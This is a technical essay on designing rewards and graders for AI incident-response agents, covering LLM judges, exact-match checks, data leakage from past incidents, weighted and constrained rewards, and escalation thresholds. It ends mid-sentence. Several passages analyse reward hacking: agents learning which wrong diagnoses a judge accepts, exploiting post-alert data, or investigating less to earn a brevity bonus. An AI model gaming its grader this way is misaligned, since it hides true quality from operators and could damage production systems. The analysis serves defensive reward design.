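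Suppose an agent reports that the checkout service is short of memory because more customers have arrived. It identifies the right service and symptoms and implicates nothing else, so it gets all six points for localisation and scope. It gets none for characterisation, because it misses the leak, gives no detail of the faulty release and names the wrong type of fault. Its score of 6/9 is a fail, because Clark and colleagues chose the pass mark so that no diagnosis can pass while missing an entire dimension. An agent acting on this diagnosis will add replicas to handle the supposed surge in customers instead of removing the leak.

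To test the judge, a human expert labelled 100 diagnoses, and three language models graded the same ones. Clark and colleagues report the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the human expert | 88% | 0.76 |
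| GPT-5.4 and the human expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

Clark and colleagues take the close agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 as a sign that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist rather than on which model applies it. I think the numbers justify less confidence in that conclusion.

GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert on 15 of the 100 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, but the two models disagreed with each other on only 3. Because the verdicts were pass or fail, GPT-5.4 must also have disagreed with the expert on all 12 of the diagnoses where Kimi did. If the expert was right, both models made the same 12 mistakes, and using one to check the other would have caught none of them. The choice of model also mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, SREGym's default judge, disagreed with the expert on only 5 diagnoses.

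A judge that makes five errors in 100 may be accurate enough for ranking agents. Training requires a more accurate judge, because the agent can learn what kind of wrong diagnosis the judge accepts and produce more of it. Scale Labs warns that in this kind of training, a judge's scores can keep rising while true quality falls.

The method also requires somebody to know the true cause. SREGym injects its own faults, so the cause is known. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, collected labelled incidents from hundreds of its own teams to evaluate its investigation agent. It gives the agent archived telemetry from each incident, and a language model scores the agent's conclusions on several criteria. Datadog aligns these scores with human judgements before converting them to a pass or fail.

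### An exact match with an expert's repair

Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that a language model grades the agent's reasoning, investigation and tool use against examples that human experts have verified, while ordinary code grades the final repair. The repair passes only if it exactly matches the recorded one, including details such as which program to roll back and to which version, so an answer that just says "rollback" fails.

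This check is fast, returns the same result every time, and doesn't require running the repair. Google can therefore apply it to past incidents, using labels that engineers confirm during their normal incident work. The strictness is sensible for an agent whose output will run on a production system, where rolling back the wrong program could cause a second outage.

However, most incidents have more than one good repair. If the expert rolled back a release and the agent proposes switching off only the faulty feature, the score counts the agent's repair as a failure, even though it is less disruptive. Google presents the score as an evaluation, where this error only makes an agent look worse than it is. If the score were used as a reward, it would also train the agent to copy the expert's habits, including the poor ones.

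The checkout incident shows how much the checks' results can differ. Suppose each check runs an hour after the agent acts, and the shop's records show that an engineer rolled back the release.

| Action | Checkout latency is under 300 ms | Fault is gone and the shop is healthy | Action matches the recorded rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Double the replicas | Pass | Fail | Fail |
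| Roll back the release | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Escalate to an engineer | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Raise the alert threshold | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The diagnosis check has no column because its result doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. An agent that correctly identifies the leak as the cause passes the check even if it then restarts the service every six hours.

If the release also closed a security hole, only the exact-match check could reject the rollback, because an engineer who knew about the hole would have recorded a different repair. Comparing the agent's repair with an expert's brings some of the expert's knowledge of the context into the reward, which can make up for much of the check's rigidity.

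### A correct diagnosis and a working repair

SREGym's results from May 2026 show that agents do not reliably repair the incidents they understand, or understand the ones they repair. Clark and colleagues tested three agents: Stratus, which specialises in operations, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Across all combinations of agent and model, with and without noise, correct diagnoses ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and working repairs from 40.4% to 78.5%. The table gives the runs without noise. Its last column is the share of runs with a working repair but without a correct diagnosis.

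| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both in one run | Repair without a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 14.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 23.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 13.0% |

Between 16% and 32% of the working repairs came from agents that had submitted a wrong diagnosis. Some of these agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied a repair that usually works. Others noticed that the failure persisted, changed their minds and tried something else. In other runs, the diagnosis was correct but the repair failed. Overall, 26% to 30% of runs had only one of the two right, so a reward for the diagnosis would have differed from a reward for the repair.

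Rewarding the repair makes sense because customers benefit from it and a program can check it by running the system, without judging a written explanation. But a reward for the repair alone reinforces lucky guesses as strongly as sound reasoning, and guessing can lead to more repair attempts. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. On a production system, each extra attempt is another change that could cause harm.

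Rewarding the diagnosis alone is safer during training, because the agent only has to read data. It doesn't teach the agent to repair anything, though. Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, built a diagnosis program around Jev, a model that only chooses among answers supplied to it. Ordinary code collects the evidence, and Jev picks the likely origin and the observations that support it. The program passed 80 of 105 diagnoses, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. It cannot issue a single repair command. (Su and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.70, which also works out at seven "yes" answers out of nine.)

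A designer can reward the agent only when both checks pass, as SREGym does in its end-to-end score. That removes the reward for lucky repairs, but it also gives nothing to an agent that ended an outage and misread the cause. I would use it where engineers rely on the agent's explanation to prevent the next incident, and elsewhere give some credit for the repair alone. Work on coding agents suggests that executed tests and a model's judgement can complement each other. In *SWE-RM* (2025), adding a model-based grader to training based on executed tests raised the share of solved problems by 3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Whether operations agents would see a similar gain is an open question.

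Agents have improved quickly on these checks since May. In October 2026, *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the coding company Cognition's agent scored 100% end to end on SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of 17 faults. Another agent, CloudThinker, also scored 100%. The best published scores with some older models are lower, at 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.5% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

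SREGym-Lite is now a poor source of rewards for agents that strong. When every attempt passes, all attempts get the same reward, and a trainer that compares them has no differences to use. On the full benchmark in May, every run of Stratus and Claude Code would have received a pass-or-fail reward of 0 for diagnosing a fault that made a disk return occasional read errors. No run scored above 0.22 on the diagnosis, about two questions out of nine, and all of them blamed the application's code. Using the score S as the reward would at least distinguish runs that earned one point from runs that earned two, although those points came from locating the fault or its scope, not from understanding it.

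### Training on incidents that are already over

A company's own incidents are an alternative to injected faults. Each comes with telemetry, a record of what the engineers did and, if they wrote a review afterwards, an agreed cause to grade against. *a world model for operations* (2026) points out that these records supply a reward without a simulator, but that a well-run service may produce only a couple of dozen useful reviews a year. Coding models, by comparison, were trained on millions of checkable problems.

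In November 2026, ResolveAI announced SRE-1, a model trained to investigate production alerts. It has 27 billion parameters and started from an open-weight model. The company trained it with reinforcement learning alone, in a final run of 7.4 days on up to 512 graphics processors. The test set was 49 difficult production cases, each investigated five times. Training raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8% on the same incidents with the same tools, which matches 17 and 95 passes out of 245 investigations. Five SRE-1 investigations combined matched the strongest general-purpose model in the company's comparison, at lower cost.

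An improvement of 32 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even if the five investigations of each case are so alike that there are effectively only 49 independent results. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve diagnosis on real incidents. SRE-1's task was to find the cause, so the result doesn't show that the same training would produce better repairs.

ResolveAI has not disclosed how it graded the investigations, in the announcement or on its research page. The grader could have been a language model, a rule that matches labels, a group of engineers or some mixture. The company also doesn't say whether a partly correct cause earned partial credit, how many incidents it trained on, or whether the reward and the final test used the same grader. The last point matters most, because if the grader was the same, some of the 32 points could come from learning to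 write what that grader scores highly. ResolveAI does list "verifier models, reward systems" among its research topics, along with ways to measure performance when there is no clean record of the right answer.

Datadog released Scout 1.0, another specialised investigation model, a month earlier. According to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026), the company trained it to make investigations cheap enough to run more often and earlier in an incident.

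ResolveAI discloses that during training it pinned every tool to the moment the alert fired, so the model could not see anything that happened later. Without this precaution, an agent that trains on past incidents can find the answer in data recorded after the alert.

Suppose the checkout alert fired at 14:00, and an engineer rolled back the release at 14:30. An agent that can query the whole day's data will find the rollback in the change log and see memory use return to normal ten minutes later. It can correctly blame the release without examining any earlier evidence. The agent passes the check and is rewarded, so training strengthens its habit of looking for what the engineers did next. In a live incident at 14:01, the rollback would not have happened yet, so the agent could not rely on it. If the test incidents also included data from after the alert, the agent's test scores would not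 reveal this problem.

For metrics, the designer can simply hide every reading with a later timestamp. Documents are harder, because people edit them. A ticket that an engineer opened at 14:00 as "Checkout slow" may be renamed "Memory leak in new checkout release" by the evening but keep its original creation time. Someone may have added the leak to the runbook because of this incident, and a search for similar past incidents may return the incident itself. The designer needs each of these records as it stood at 14:00. If the company published an account of the outage, the language model may already have been trained on it, and restricting the model's tools will not remove what it learned.

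Pinning the tools also removes legitimate evidence. An engineer who starts work at 14:00 has ten more minutes of telemetry by 14:10, and can restart one replica to see whether its memory fills up again. A frozen record cannot show the result of an action that nobody took at the time. Clark and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks built on static snapshots for leaving out the work of probing a system and watching how it responds. An agent can learn how to read evidence from frozen incidents, but to learn which experiment to try next, it needs a system that reacts to what it does.

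## Combining several goals into one number

Two repairs can both pass an outcome check and still differ in how much downtime, computing power and disruption they cause. A learning algorithm cannot rank them until someone reduces these differences to a single number. Most designers use a weighted sum:

R = −(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Each c is a measured harm, such as minutes of outage, and each w is a weight the designer chooses. Doubling every weight doubles every reward but leaves their order unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. A designer can therefore set one weight to 1, such as the weight on minutes of outage, and choose each other weight by deciding how many minutes of outage would be as bad as one unit of that harm.

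### Setting weights from stated trade-offs

In the checkout example, let the unit be one minute of outage, and compare the two temporary repairs over one day. (How the permanent repairs compare depends on how many days the reward counts.) The leak returns every 6 hours after a restart, so the agent restarts the service four times and causes 4 × 2 = 8 minutes of outage. Doubling the replicas lasts 12 hours, so two repairs of 3 minutes each cause 6 minutes of outage, and the extra replicas use 24 units of compute. If a unit of compute costs p outage minutes, the restart is cheaper when

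8 < 6 + 24p, or p > 1/12.

The choice depends on whether the shop values a unit of compute at more or less than five seconds of outage. Few managers could name a good weight for compute, but most could say whether they would buy 24 units to avoid two minutes of outage. The shop can also calculate the price from its accounts. If a minute of outage loses $120 in profit and a unit of compute costs $0.50, then p = 1/240, and doubling the replicas wins with a total of 6.1, against 8 for the restart. The restart would win only if a unit cost more than $10.

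A third goal can move the break-even point between the other two. Every change to a running system might go wrong, so the shop may want to penalise churn, the number of changes a controller makes. The restart policy makes four changes a day and the doubling policy makes two. If each change counts as c outage minutes, the total is 8 + 4c for the restart policy and 6 + 2c + 24p for the doubling policy, and the break-even value of p, the weight on compute, rises to (1 + c)/12.

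| Price of a compute unit | Price of a change | Daily cost of restarting | Daily cost of doubling replicas | Cheaper repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/240 | 0 | 8 | 6.1 | Double the replicas |
| 1/8 | 0 | 8 | 9 | Restart |
| 1/8 | 1 | 12 | 11 | Double the replicas |

These trade-offs are hard to see in many published rewards, because the designers first rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 and then choose weights that add up to 1. Suppose the shop divides outage by 60 minutes and compute by 24 units, then gives each a weight of 0.5. With these equal weights, a unit of compute counts as much as 60/24 = 2.5 minutes of outage, which is 30 times the break-even value. The agent will therefore restart the service every six hours instead of doubling the replicas. It would double them only if the shop reduced the weight on compute below about 0.03.

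Rossi, in *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment*, shows how strongly such weights affect behaviour. A simulated application could run up to ten replicas and had a target response time of 15 milliseconds. The same learning algorithm trained under three weightings:

| Weight on response time | Weight on resources | Time over the target | Average replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
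| 1 | 0 | 1.05% | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39.23% | 3.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 88.51% | 1.58 |

An operator who weighted the goals equally would get a service that misses its target two-fifths of the time. The weights also predict behaviour only if the agent learns well. A simpler algorithm in the same experiment did worse on both goals with equal weights than with all the weight on response time, missing the target more often (13.26% against 3.15%) and using more replicas (5.13 against 4.17). Rossi attributes this to the algorithm still exploring, but a designer who saw only those results might have blamed the weights.

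A weighted sum never selects some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose another temporary repair caused 7.4 minutes of outage a day and used 12 units of compute. It would beat the restart only if p were below 0.05, and beat doubling the replicas only if p were above about 0.117, so it could never have the lowest total of the three. Alternating daily between the other two repairs would do better on average, with 7 minutes of outage and 12 units of compute, but it would need 24 units every second day. An operator with only 12 spare units would have to set a limit on compute instead of a weight. *Hybrid Orchestration of Edge AI and Microservices via Graph-based Self-Imitation Learning* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with an agent that places services on servers. It rewards the agent almost entirely for reducing delay and treats each server's capacity as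 a hard limit.

### An autoscaler that could make changes almost for free

Penalizing changes matters most for capacity controllers, because they act so often. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) gives a widely cited example, an autoscaler that can change both the number of containers (isolated running copies of an application) and the share of a processor each one gets. Its cost function has three terms, for slow responses, resources and reconfigurations.

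The penalty for reconfiguration was very small from the beginning. Rossi's (2018) slides on an early version, *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning*, list weights of 0.98 for performance, 0.019 for resources and 0.001 for reconfiguration. If each term runs from 0 to 1, the penalty for one interval of slow responses equals the penalty for 980 reconfigurations. According to the slides, changing a container's processor share makes the application unavailable for a time.

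Six versions of the agent had reconfiguration rates between 34% and 93%, presumably as a share of decision steps. The two with the lowest rates, 34% and 47%, also missed the response-time target least often, at 1.15% and 1.60% of the time. The other four reconfigured at rates of 77% or more and missed the target between 18% and 28% of the time. Their extra changes evidently did not improve performance, and the cost function, with a weight of 0.001, barely penalized those changes.

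In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues re-examined the published autoscaler, whose weights were 0.90 for meeting the service level, 0.09 for resources and 0.01 for churn. They ran it on 30 separate windows of the original workload and compared it with the simulator's built-in threshold rule. Under normal conditions, the learned policy made about 1,500 reconfigurations per window, while the rule made 56. The rule's total cost was also 99 units lower. When they raised the churn weight from 0.01 to 0.30, the gap grew to 487 units.

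The paper's tables give the rule's lead under the same normal conditions as 85.8 units, and the text does not reconcile this with 99. The churn penalty may explain the difference. The lead grows by 388 units when the penalty per reconfiguration rises by 0.29, which implies a difference of about 1,338 penalized reconfigurations per window. At a penalty of 0.01, these would add about 13.4 units, and 85.8 + 13.4 = 99.2. At 0.30 they would add 401, and 85.8 + 401 = 487. So 85.8 appears to be the lead before the churn penalty, while 99 and 487 include it. This is an inference, and it does not fully fit, because 1,500 − 56 is 1,444, not 1,338. Rounding may account for some of the difference. The figures to compare for the effect of the churn penalty are 99 and 487, and 85.8 is the figure for the main experiment.

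On this reading, churn accounts for about a seventh of the rule's lead at the published weight and more than four-fifths at the higher one. Under normal conditions, the rule would have won at any churn weight of zero or more, because it made fewer changes and was ahead on the other penalties. Khilji and colleagues found that changing the weight didn't change the winner in their other test conditions either.

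The figure of 487 units applies a churn penalty of 0.30 to the behaviour of an agent trained with a lower one. An agent trained with the 0.30 penalty would probably make fewer changes, so the figure does not estimate how badly such an agent would do. A single total can also hide large differences in behaviour. A reader who saw only a gap of 99 units would not guess that one controller made 27 times as many changes as the other.

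Khilji and colleagues therefore recommend reporting service-level violations, churn, overload peaks and the slowest response times separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. This is good advice for evaluation, but training still requires a choice of weights because the algorithm has to rank behaviours. Khilji and colleagues also call it a category error to trade a service-level objective (SLO) against other goals, because operators regard it as a condition that the system must meet. With a penalty, an agent can still violate the SLO whenever the gains on other goals are large enough. But an SLO also comes with an error budget, which permits a limited amount of failure, and a penalty can help an agent decide when to use it.

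### A reward for writing repair scripts

E2E-REME, the language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write repair playbooks, has a reward that mixes the result of a repair with the quality of the script:

R = 1 × success + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × execution + 0.5 × brevity − 2 × unsafe

Success is 1 if the fault is gone and 0 otherwise. Structure measures whether the playbook is well formed, execution measures whether its tasks run without errors, and brevity measures how few tokens (pieces of words) the model used in its reasoning. Unsafe is 1 if the playbook contains a forbidden or risky operation, even if the repair works. Zhang and colleagues describe brevity as encouraging concise reasoning "when remediation succeeds", although the formula itself doesn't include that condition. If brevity counts only after a success, and the three quality scores run from 0 to 1, the possible totals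 are:

| Result | Lowest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe success | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Unsafe failure | −2.0 | −1.8 |

The ranges don't overlap, so the formula ranks the four results. Even the best unsafe success scores below the worst safe failure. This order requires a penalty above 1.7, the most that a successful script can earn, and the penalty of 2 leaves a margin of 0.3. If brevity also counted after a failure, a safe failure could earn up to 0.7, but the order would stay the same.

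A penalty large enough to rank the outcomes correctly can still be far too small to make an agent cautious, because the agent often has to act without knowing which outcome will follow. Suppose a script always repairs the fault and earns full marks for quality, but the model cannot tell whether the grader will class one of its commands as unsafe. If the probability of that is u, the script earns 1.7 − 2u on average. This is more than the 0.2 for a harmless failure whenever u is below 75%. To make the model refuse a 5% risk, the penalty would have to exceed 30.

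### Rewards relative to a group

Zhang and colleagues train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

A group with one perfect repair, two harmless failures and one unsafe success has an average reward of (1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3)/4 = 0.45. If the perfect repair were another harmless failure, the average would be 0.075.

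| Attempt | Reward in the group with a repair | Advantage | Reward in the group without one | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | +1.25 | 0.2 | +0.125 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.2 | +0.125 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.2 | +0.125 |
| D (unsafe) | −0.3 | −0.75 | −0.3 | −0.375 |

Attempts B and C are the same scripts with the same rewards in both groups. Training discourages them in the group with a safe repair and reinforces them in the group without one, so the model learns to write tidy, harmless scripts that repair nothing.

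Giving harmless failures a positive advantage is partly what the designer asked for, since a harmless failure is better than an unsafe script. They would still have a positive advantage if failed attempts earned no credit for structure and execution, because they would score 0 and the average would be −0.075.

Learning can stop when all four attempts at a fault fail harmlessly and get the same score, because the trainer learns from differences between scores. Training on a hard fault therefore requires enough attempts, or a good enough starting model, for some attempts to succeed.

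Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model, E2E-REME, to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model tried to repair faults in their benchmark, and E2E-REME learned from the attempts that worked. They then trained E2E-REME with reinforcement learning on simulated faults. The table shows the share of faults it repaired after each stage on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made of small services.

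| Training so far | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average time, easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model, Qwen3-8B) | 30.43% | 20.83% | 15.56% | 359 s |
| Imitation | 34.78% | 24.49% | 22.50% | 264 s |
| Imitation and simulation | 86.96% | 85.71% | 69.62% | 36 s |

Reinforcement learning in simulation produced most of the improvement. It raised the number of successful repairs on the 23 easy cases from 8 to 20. A final stage of training on engineers' corrections added 4 to 9 percentage points.

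These results are strong evidence that a weighted reward can teach a small model to repair injected faults. They do not show that the weights were well chosen, because the experiment added whole stages of training and never varied the terms of the reward. The model was also trained and tested on the same benchmark, with the same seven kinds of fault, so some of the gain may come from learning repairs specific to those faults.

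### Brevity and investigation

The weight of 0.5 on brevity is large. A model that always succeeds but gets no brevity score earns 1.2 on average, assuming its scripts are safe and well made, which is the same as a model that succeeds only two times in three with full brevity. An operator would almost certainly reject that trade-off if asked to state it, since a few thousand tokens cost far less than an outage.

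The bonus might also discourage a model from gathering evidence before it acts. This is an inference from the formula, and no published experiment on repair agents tests it directly. It also assumes that the brevity score counts the tokens a model uses to investigate, which Zhang and colleagues do not specify. Suppose acting at once gives a brevity score of 1 and investigating first reduces it to 0.6. If the chance of success is p without investigation and p′ with it, the average rewards are:

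- Act at once: 0.2 + 1.5p
- Investigate first: 0.2 + 1.3p′

Investigating raises the average reward only if the success rate with investigation, p′, is at least 15% higher than the rate without it, p. A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs to reach only about 23%, but one that succeeds 80% of the time needs to reach about 92%. If the model already succeeds more than 87% of the time, even an investigation that guaranteed success would lower its average reward.

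The bonus would therefore do the most harm on familiar incidents, where the main reason to investigate is to catch exceptions. Rolling back a faulty release is usually right, so an agent with this reward would stop reading the release notes and fail to notice the occasional release that also closes a security hole.

E2E-REME's behaviour is consistent with this worry but does not confirm it. The model averaged about 1,550 to 2,220 tokens per repair, fewer than any of the nine general-purpose models compared. At the other extreme, Qwen3-Plus averaged more than 127,000 on one set of cases, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to needless commands with very long outputs. Some of the tokens E2E-REME saved would probably have been wasted, and it also had the highest success rate.

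Each report in the benchmark already names the faulty service and the type of fault, so further investigation can help only a little. When Zhang and colleagues removed the component that gathers evidence from a system running Qwen3-Plus, success fell by only 1.66 percentage points on average. Removing the step in which the model reflects on a failed repair lowered success by 5.53 points. On real incidents, where someone still has to find the cause, investigating less could reduce success much more.

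Work on mathematics problems provides more direct evidence about brevity bonuses. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave language models one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Because brevity is easier to learn than mathematics, a small model earned nearly all the length points within about 100 training steps. Its accuracy fell during that time, then partly recovered.

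In a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with the researchers' own training method. The model had scored 55.4% before any training with these rewards.

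That supports the condition in E2E-REME's reward and shows that a model can learn to be brief without losing accuracy. But those mathematics problems contained all the information needed to solve them. A repair agent has to find its information, so saving tokens can mean acting on less of it. Retraining E2E-REME without the brevity bonus, on incidents whose cause the report does not name, would show whether the bonus reduces useful investigation.

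### When the training method changes the weights

The training algorithm may distort even carefully chosen trade-offs between goals. E2E-REME's version of GRPO only subtracts the group's average score. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread, so that every group with any variation has a similar influence. In the example above, this would raise the advantage of a harmless failure in the group without a safe repair from 0.125 to 0.5, but the advantage of the perfect repair only from 1.25 to 1.44. The harmless failure would then be reinforced about a third as strongly as the perfect repair, up from a tenth.

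Liu and colleagues identify a related loss of information. Suppose a task has two goals worth one point each, and the model makes two attempts. Standard GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether they score 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though meeting both goals is better than meeting one. Their alternative, GDPO, standardises the scores for each goal separately within the group before adding the results, so scores of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. In tests with a small model that learned to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

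Leaving out the division without any other change worked badly in that experiment because the model never learned the required format. E2E-REME's training also leaves it out, apparently without this problem, perhaps because the model had already learned to write valid playbooks in the imitation stage.

Standardising each reward separately helps when goals have no common unit. *Two is better than one* (2026) used one reward that ran from 0 to 1 and another, a measure of the model's confidence, that had a much larger scale. When it added them directly, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on training, and the other had little effect.

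If the designer has worked out exchange rates between the goals, however, standardising each goal separately discards them. Suppose the shop counts a unit of compute as half a minute of outage. Restarting then has a penalty of 8 and doubling the replicas has a penalty of 6 + 12 = 18, so restarting is better. In a group with one attempt of each kind, standardisation turns both the difference of 2 outage minutes and the difference of 24 compute units into a gap of 1.41 standard deviations, which hides how much larger the compute difference is. The method then applies the weights of 1 for outage and 0.5 for compute, and doubling the replicas comes out ahead because outage has the larger weight.

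*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly argues, in general terms, that standardising each reward still weights them implicitly and that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other. A designer with real prices should add up the costs first and give the trainer the total.

Weights also change when two terms measure the same thing. If the shop penalises each minute of outage and also each minute in which the checkout violates its SLO, most bad minutes count twice. If the two always coincide and have equal weights, the daily penalty is 16 for restarting and 12 + 24p for doubling the replicas. The break-even weight on compute, p, doubles to 1/6 of an outage minute, even though nobody decided that outages had become more serious.

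Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured this overlap while training a model to call software tools. Terms shared between rewards accounted for an estimated 34% of the variation in the combined signal with two rewards and 57% with four. Their remedy transforms the rewards so that they are no longer correlated before adding them, but it can give a reward a negative weight. With two rewards weighted a and b, the lighter one reverses when their correlation exceeds

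2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the rewards for accuracy and formatting had a correlation of about 0.98, and training reduced the average formatting reward from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calling with three or four rewards, the method earned about 4% more reward than GDPO during training, but its accuracy on new problems was no better.

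Olaleye and colleagues also note that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards, as prices do. For the checkout, the shop can drop one of the two outage terms. If it wants to keep both because they sometimes differ, it can penalize each bad minute once, whether one or both measurements detect it.

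## Limiting harm and deciding when not to act

A wrong repair can do more damage than the original fault. Restarting a service that keeps data in memory can corrupt transactions in progress, and rolling back a healthy replica removes capacity that customers may need. Every repair changes a running system, and *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), an agent that acts typically fails by making a "wrong change at the wrong time". A weighted penalty discourages such changes, but the agent also needs an alternative, such as escalating, and a way to decide when to use it.

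### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Suppose a successful repair earns +1, a failed one earns −k, and an escalation earns e. Ignoring partial repairs, a repair that succeeds with probability p earns p − k(1 − p) on average. The agent gains by acting only if this exceeds e, which means

p > (k + e) / (1 + k).

If e = 0, the agent should act when its chance of success is above 50% for k = 1, or above 80% for k = 4. e can be positive when an engineer will probably solve the incident, or negative when the engineer's time is expensive or other incidents need it more.

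The agent sends more work to people when it is unsure more often. Suppose its chance of success is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across incidents. The table gives the threshold and, in brackets, the share of incidents that the agent escalates.

| Penalty for a failed repair | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.25 (0%) | 0.50 (0%) | 0.75 (50%) |
| k = 4 | 0.70 (40%) | 0.80 (60%) | 0.90 (80%) |

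With k = 4, lowering e from 0.5 to −0.5 halves the number of escalations. An IT team could use a lower e at night, when waking an engineer is more disruptive. The rule also depends on the agent knowing its chance of success. If k = 4 and the agent estimates that a repair has an 85% chance of success when the true chance is 70%, it will act and earn −0.5 on average, although escalating would have earned 0.

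The 1 + k in the formula is the total reward an agent loses by failing, which is the penalty k plus the 1 it would have earned by succeeding. Setting penalties without counting the missed reward can distort an operator's priorities. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru, 2026) proves this for a simulated system that assigns computing tasks to nearby or distant servers. Its operator considers a late critical task five times as bad as a late routine one. If the penalties are 10 and 2 and each punctual task earns +1, the agent loses 11 for a late critical task and 3 for a late routine one, a ratio of only 3.7. Penalties of 10.67 and 1.33 restore the ratio of five. In a larger test system with three classes of task, even an agent that perfectly maximized the uncorrected reward had costs 10.4% above the minimum. A shop that wants failed repairs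 on the checkout to count five times as much as failed repairs on product pictures needs the same correction.

### Setting a cap instead of a penalty

To choose k, an operator has to say how many successes would make up for one failure. Many would find it easier to say how many failures they can tolerate. A constrained Markov decision process uses that figure directly. It adds a cost c to the usual model, here 1 for a failed repair and 0 otherwise, and a cap ε (epsilon) on the expected total:

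maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ε.

A common training method turns the cap into an adjustable penalty λ (lambda), known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the cost. After each round of training, the program updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − ε)).

The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. When failures exceed the cap, λ rises, and when they are below it, λ falls, but never below zero.

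In the earlier example, the penalty for each failure is now k + λ. With k = 1, e = 0 and λ = 0, the agent acts on every incident and 25% of its repairs fail. Suppose the operator caps failures at 4% of all incidents and the step size is 10. The first update adds 10 × (0.25 − 0.04) = 2.1 to λ. The threshold rises to 3.1/4.1, or about 0.76, and failures fall to 6%. Later updates are smaller because failures exceed the cap by less, and λ gradually approaches 3. When λ is 3, the total penalty is 4, the threshold is 0.8 and failures are exactly 4% of incidents.

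The cap therefore leads to the same behaviour as k = 4, but the operator chose a failure rate and training found the matching penalty. The agent escalates 60% of incidents, and 10% of the repairs it carries out fail, which is 4% of all incidents. A reader who sees only a "failure rate" needs to know which of these two percentages it means.

Golla and colleagues show two ways the method can fall short. They capped the rate of late critical tasks at 2.1%, the rate under the best possible policy. The multiplier started at 10 and had reached only 13.7 when training ended. Late critical tasks averaged 2.6%, and only one of ten trained agents met the cap.

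They also rebuilt a published design that aimed for at most 5% late tasks in each of two classes, critical and routine. No policy in their system could meet that target in both classes. The penalties for late tasks kept rising, and the routine penalty rose more in proportion, which reduced the operator's 5:1 priority for critical tasks to between 1.5:1 and 2:1. The agents were late on 5.6% to 7.1% of critical tasks, compared with 2.9% for an agent with fixed penalties.

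An agent can always meet a cap on failed repairs by escalating every incident, but a cap on downtime can be impossible to meet because an incident may exceed it before the agent has done anything.

### A repair agent that can decline to act

In July 2026, Dai and colleagues applied a constrained process to their repair agent, which can also escalate, wait or do nothing. An escalation earns e = 0, whether or not the engineer then solves the incident. The paper does not give the value of the failure penalty.

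The agent also judges how a repair might go wrong. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache, when each has a 70% chance of success. The threshold rule would allow both with k = 1 and neither with k = 4, although restarting the database is clearly riskier. Their agent therefore estimates three quantities for each repair:

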